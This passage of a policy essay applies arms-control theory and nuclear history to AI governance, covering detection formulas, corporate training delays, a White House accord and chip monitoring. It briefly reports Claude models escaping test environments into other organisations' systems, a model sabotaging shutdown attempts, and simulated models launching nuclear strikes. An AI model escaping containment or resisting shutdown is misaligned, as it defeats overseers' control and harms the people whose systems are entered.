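Here *p* is the chance that others detect a violation, *L* is what the state loses if they do, *G* is the military gain from cheating without being caught, and *V* is the civilian value that the state gives up by complying. The left side is the expected punishment. The right side is the expected military gain plus the civilian value, which in this simple version the cheat recovers whether or not anyone catches it. Solving for *p* gives the chance of detection needed:

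p ≥ (G + V) / (G + L)

The table sets the military gain at 10 and compares two levels of punishment.

| Civilian value given up | Detection needed if punishment costs 30 | Detection needed if punishment costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 14% |
| 15 | 62.5% | 36% |
| 30 | 100% | 57% |

If the punishment for cheating is 30 and a state gives up no civilian value by complying, inspectors can miss three violations out of four and still deter cheating. If the civilian value is 30, they must catch every violation, and above 30 even perfect inspection is not enough. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because if a state accepts inspections with at most a 50 per cent chance of detection, the agreement holds only when the civilian value it gives up is 10 or less.

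When the military form of a technology is easy to tell apart from the civilian form, violations are easier to detect, and governments can ban the military form while giving up almost no civilian value. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members keep their reactors, but inspectors then have to watch those reactors closely.

A heavier punishment can make up for weaker detection, but only if other countries are willing to impose it. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay based on another analysis of the Uppsala database, argues that inspection lets countries see violations but gives them no power to enforce the rules, since a Security Council veto can protect an ally. Chemical weapons inspectors ran into this problem with Syria and Russia.

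The formula also leaves out fear. A government that expects a technology to harm its own country has a further reason not to build it. If it values that harm at 15, the fear cancels a civilian value of 15, and the detection needed falls from 62.5 per cent to 25 per cent. Fear of the rival raises the detection needed, because it makes a secret military advantage seem more valuable. With no civilian value, raising the military gain from 10 to 30 doubles the detection needed from 25 to 50 per cent.

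Substitutes and side payments can also make agreement easier, as DuPont's new chemicals and the Multilateral Fund did with CFCs. The formula treats a state as a single decision-maker, although companies may receive most of the civilian value while the government faces the punishment. It also leaves out false alarms, which reduce a state's reason to comply because inspectors may sometimes accuse it even when it does.

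### Who would have gained from the technologies left unused

AI Impacts studied three technologies that people held back from despite large apparent benefits, including nuclear power and geoengineering. Geoengineering is the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost of such spraying at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the worldwide benefit at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The cost excludes harm from side effects such as changes in rainfall.

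Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering research, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups have campaigned against particular experiments. According to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), researchers had by then done little beyond computer modelling and a handful of small outdoor tests. The city council of Alameda, California, unanimously rejected one proposed experiment after residents raised concerns about health and secrecy. Opponents say nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but showing this would require research, so the restraint partly sustains itself.

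The third case was the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethical objections to infecting healthy people were one reason. Regulators are also blamed when something they approved goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well.

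The large sums in these cases may exaggerate the temptation, because the civilian value that matters in the formula is the part that goes to whoever makes the decision. Most of the benefit of a cooler climate would go to people outside the country that paid for it, though AI Impacts thinks a large country could still gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year. Vaccine makers had little to gain from finishing a month or two sooner, because demand would still be there. AI Impacts cannot say whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases demonstrate strong restraint. Genentech's owners, by contrast, could expect to keep much of what their gene splicing earned.

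*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives a much longer list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, a Soviet computer network and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Many of these were arguably unpromising anyway. A bomb that size, for example, would have had few sensible targets. Heavy batteries and short range are also a likelier explanation for the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century than Maas's suggestion that petrol cars seemed more masculine.

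Maas replies that people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked, because unbuilt weapons are mostly forgotten. He grants that cost and poor prospects explain some of his cases, but finds that leaders in a few others were genuinely concerned about risks, treaties or public pressure. His best evidence is that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or started. These governments knew the bomb worked, though many had an ally's protection or too little money.

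He also finds that restraint was easier when development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, would have earned nothing until one could fly safely, whereas gene splicing was producing insulin within a few years.

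## What the record suggests for artificial intelligence

Unlike the developers of nuclear-powered aircraft, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) can sell each new model (the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant) while they work on the next. AI is therefore a test of whether fear can restrain a technology that already makes a lot of money. By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were calling for slower development, but neither they nor their governments had publicly agreed on any limit.

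### Who is afraid of AI

Public worry about AI varies widely between countries. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. The median was 34 per cent. Pew did not survey China, but people there seem much less worried. Edelman, a public relations firm, found the same year that 72 per cent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans. Public fear of AI is therefore weaker in China than in the United States, and the Chinese government also has less need to respond to it.

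People worry that AI will cause job losses and fraud as well as catastrophe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, addressed a more extreme danger in a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can control superintelligence and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In a poll for the institute, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it, though respondents did not have to give anything up to say so.

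Elite fear became much more visible in September 2026. A researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development needed to slow down (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). In November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted whether the companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026).

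Some of this fear has a basis in recent events. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. None did harm on the scale of the Castle Bravo test, but they involved the behaviour people had warned about.

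Company leaders also have commercial reasons to talk about danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition for customers and investors makes AI riskier, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. The United States was in a similar position in 1958, when its advisers expected a halt in nuclear testing to preserve the American lead. In both cases, the leader could benefit from a halt and still fear the technology.

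### What AI earns

Governments, not consumers, pay companies to make nuclear weapons, and a government that gives up a warhead saves money. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and its makers have promised investors enormous growth.

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest on record. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing, which it can hardly afford unless sales keep growing.

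Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93 per cent of that, some $108 billion, came from data centres. Those three months of data-centre sales exceed the roughly $95 billion a year that American nuclear forces are expected to cost over the coming decade.

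In the compliance formula, this money raises the civilian value that a state gives up by accepting limits, so deterring cheating requires a higher chance of detection. The military gain from cheating may also be large, because the same models can help armies and spies. But profit can also favour restraint. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when it expected to sell the substitutes, and an AI company with a reputation for safety might gain from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced a delay in training its next model, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost it much, although other news may have moved the price.

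### What one company did and what rivals agreed

Anthropic announced that delay on 30 November 2026. It had put off pretraining, the first stage of training a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the company wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, or how well their behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would last longer if progress by January was too slow. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

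Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

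In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company gave up some sales, but any company has good reason to keep a faulty product off the market whatever its rivals do.

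Neither decision was coordinated restraint. Anthropic did not make its delay depend on other companies, and no rival is known to have matched it. Its decision was more like Paul Berg's choice in 1971 to postpone his virus experiment than the moratorium of 1974, when laboratories around the world waited together.

The companies came closest to coordinating on 12 September, when the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman's commitment was reciprocal, but evaluators slow a company down only if someone acts on what they find. The laboratories had also privately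 discussed creating a new safety body, according to *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026).

On 29 September the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Under the accord, each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord does not limit how fast companies develop models or how powerful the models can be. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

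| Step in 2026 | Who took it | Does it slow development? | Do rivals promise the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in training | Anthropic | Yes, by at least six weeks for one model | No |
| Shelved model | OpenAI | It delayed a release | No |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Not directly | Yes, two companies |
| White House accord | Six companies | No | Yes, without penalties |
| Channel for AI incidents | The United States and China | No | Yes |

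Companies that want to do more face a legal problem that rival governments do not. American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back a product, because they can harm customers. In September, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally coordinated a slowdown (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The companies' leaders have publicly endorsed a slower pace, but there is no public record of an agreed limit on training or release. The suit still gives their lawyers a reason to advise against one. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the companies coordinate.

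In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He hopes that a careful company can lead by example, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that this strategy encourages rivals to copy Anthropic's precautions but also to race towards superintelligence. The objection is fair, since other companies can see Anthropic's sales more easily than they can judge whether its models are safe.

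### Washington and Beijing

The American government wants to stay ahead of China and has mostly left safety to AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

Chinese leaders sound more worried. Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control, and in 2025 his government proposed an international organisation to govern it. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. But China also wants to catch up, and it has not announced any halt of its own.

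During Xi's visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026) and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The channel may help in an emergency, as the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis was meant to, but it does not require either country to give anything up.

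### What nuclear history can offer

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, examined 43 works that draw lessons from that history. They cover the first attempts to control the atom, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides researchers with well-developed ideas about deterrence and stability and cautionary examples of failed plans, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

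The 43 works cannot show whether the comparison is sound, because Hatz selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Writers who thought the comparison useless were less likely to be included. Several of the lessons are also warnings. The Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that a country will reject rules that seem to preserve its rival's lead. China could reject an American plan to freeze AI development for this reason if American companies were ahead at the time.

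Supporters of the comparison argue that if advanced AI escaped control or helped someone start a pandemic, the harm would spread beyond the country that built it. Rivals therefore share an interest in preventing this, though a country that holds back alone remains exposed.

Another argument for the comparison is that people can establish norms before a technology is fully militarised. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, call this anticipatory arms control. In April 2026 their research centre brought more than 100 people from governments, AI companies, universities and weapons laboratories to Asilomar, where biologists met in 1975 to discuss gene splicing. The organisers later published seven principles, including that people must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

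Shaw and colleagues have a good reason for wanting a new forum. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft, and the members still could not agree on a final document. But the new principles are much less demanding than the biologists' rules of 1975. They do not require any laboratory to stop an experiment, and no funder enforces them as the NIH enforced its guidelines. Shaw and colleagues also acknowledge that many AI companies and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

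### Counting chips as inspectors count uranium

The most practical idea from nuclear history is to monitor the equipment that AI needs. Companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Only a few factories can make the best chips. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that this could make the problems of checking an AI agreement no harder than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. His conclusion depends on engineers first developing secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments starting to build an inspection system before they agree on strict limits.

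Inspectors could keep accounts of chips much as the IAEA does for uranium, but they would also have to find out what the chips were doing. The computation that goes into training a model is roughly

computation = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a country has five million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and inspectors lose track of 1 per cent of them. Running at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, those 50,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. A small accounting error could therefore conceal the training of a large model, just as it can conceal the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. But chips are easier to account for than dissolved plutonium, because inspectors can count them one by one.

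Inspectors would also face problems that have no close nuclear equivalent. Chips do not give off radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to detect than nuclear material. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy the model without repeating the training. Unlike a stolen bomb, which can be used only once, a stolen model can run in many places at the same time.

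Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit on training computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a training run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve what had once required 8 × 10²⁶. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by running it for longer on each question. Governments would have to keep revising the limit, and they could disagree each time.

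### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley examines a modest version of this idea. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let a joint body monitor it. Both could keep building more powerful models, but neither could easily surprise the other. Daley thinks they might accept this if each expected that a small lead would soon disappear. If one expected a lead to become permanent, it would have little reason to warn its rival.

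Even this agreement might be hard to verify. A record of chip use that confirmed the size of a training run could also reveal how a laboratory works or how fast a country could mobilise its computers. A government that feared such spying would share less data, which would leave doubts about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use those doubts to demand closer inspection, and that would increase the fear of spying. AI could make the problem worse by helping analysts extract secrets from records that seemed harmless.

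Daley's main remedy is monitoring that confirms compliance, reveals as little else as possible, and lets the inspected country check what has been collected. New START inspectors did something similar when they counted warheads under soft covers. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tests, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a determined government.

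He also wants both countries to test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries spent about two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban. AI is moving too quickly for a programme of that length. Monitoring must also raise the alarm during training, since an alarm would be of little use once someone had copied the finished model.

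### The case against the nuclear comparison

Critics of the comparison say the two technologies developed differently. Fujimoto and Benz favour arms control for military AI, but in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) they list three differences identified by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, while AI is digital. And AI changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finished it.

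The second difference matters less than it first appears for the most powerful models, because they need huge data centres. The other differences are serious. A government can order its own weapons laboratory to stop, but in AI it would have to restrain companies with wealthy shareholders and millions of customers. The American government has so far shown little wish to do so.

Inspectors also cannot measure whether a model is dangerous. Under the INF Treaty, they could tell a banned SS-20 from the similar permitted missile by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz note that no comparable test can show in advance what harm a model might do. Researchers are examining models' internal workings to understand them, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts accept.

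In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI has low distinguishability and high integration, the combination that has produced the fewest agreements. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, gives the example of a single model that can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein. An inspector would see no change in the equipment between these tasks.

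Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants limits because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and skilled workers. They also see danger in AI itself, and cite tests in which a model sabotaged attempts to shut it down. But like the supporters of the hydrogen bomb whom Jervis described, they are more afraid of what a rival would do with a lead.

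Their argument about cheating deserves weight, given how much the Soviet Union hid from other members of the Biological Weapons Convention. But it does not rule out every agreement, since the Soviet Union also let American inspectors watch it destroy missiles under the INF Treaty. Their alternative, export controls, has a weakness similar to the one they find in arms control. They say computing power is not amenable to inspection, but the controls work only if someone can find out where the chips go. Their own evidence suggests this is difficult. Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and Chinese organisations have tried to rent such chips through cloud services.

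Critics also point out that AI has had no Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger, which helps explain why Trump can dismiss fears that Truman could not. But even Hiroshima did not lead to international control. A disaster involving AI might bring rivals together, or it might convince each of them that it needed more powerful AI to defend itself.

### Narrow limits or a general halt

The record of arms control suggests that governments are more likely to accept narrow limits on AI than to stop developing it. Costs and demands on inspectors grow quickly as limits broaden.

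| Possible limit | What rivals would need to check | Civilian value given up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people in control of nuclear launch decisions | Secret military systems | Almost none | Nearly impossible to inspect |
| Declare large training runs | Chips, electricity and computer records | Little | Better methods make the threshold outdated |
| Stop training above a danger threshold | The same, and what each model can do | Possibly very large | No agreed test of danger |
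| Halt all development of more powerful AI | Nearly every large data centre | Very large | A secret violator could gain a lead |

The first limit already exists as a political promise. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's launch systems, but each has its own reason to keep the promise, because a faulty machine could start a war that destroys the country that built it. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which older language models, acting as national leaders, sometimes escalated suddenly and even launched nuclear strikes. As with the germ weapons Nixon gave up, a government may be better off without AI control of nuclear launches whatever its rivals do.

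A duty to declare large training runs is harder to achieve but still plausible. Companies would have to give up some secrecy but could keep selling their products. Like the early nuclear agreements, the duty would cover something large that outsiders can partly see. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be a starting point, although neither government has said it wants to extend the channel this way.

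Amodei now wants laws that would block companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless their safety had improved to match. The United States could adopt such a rule alone, but it would probably be hard to sustain if Chinese companies caught up. To extend it to China, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as dangerous and how to test for it.

A ban on superintelligence would be narrower than a halt to all AI development. Its supporters can argue that, as with mirror bacteria, nobody sells superintelligence yet and an accident could kill the people who built it. But companies expect to reach it by improving the products they already sell. No obvious gap separates the last profitable model from the first one that nobody can control. A cautious ban would therefore have to stop useful work, since a more lenient one might take effect only after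 an uncontrollable model had been built.

Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that the easiest limits to agree on may not prevent a disaster. The 1963 test ban removed most of the fallout that people feared, but the superpowers then tested more often underground. A promise to declare training runs could similarly reassure the public while companies built the models that the signers of the 2025 statement want to ban. A stricter agreement would require Washington and Beijing to fear losing control of AI more than they fear falling behind each other, and neither has yet acted as if it does.
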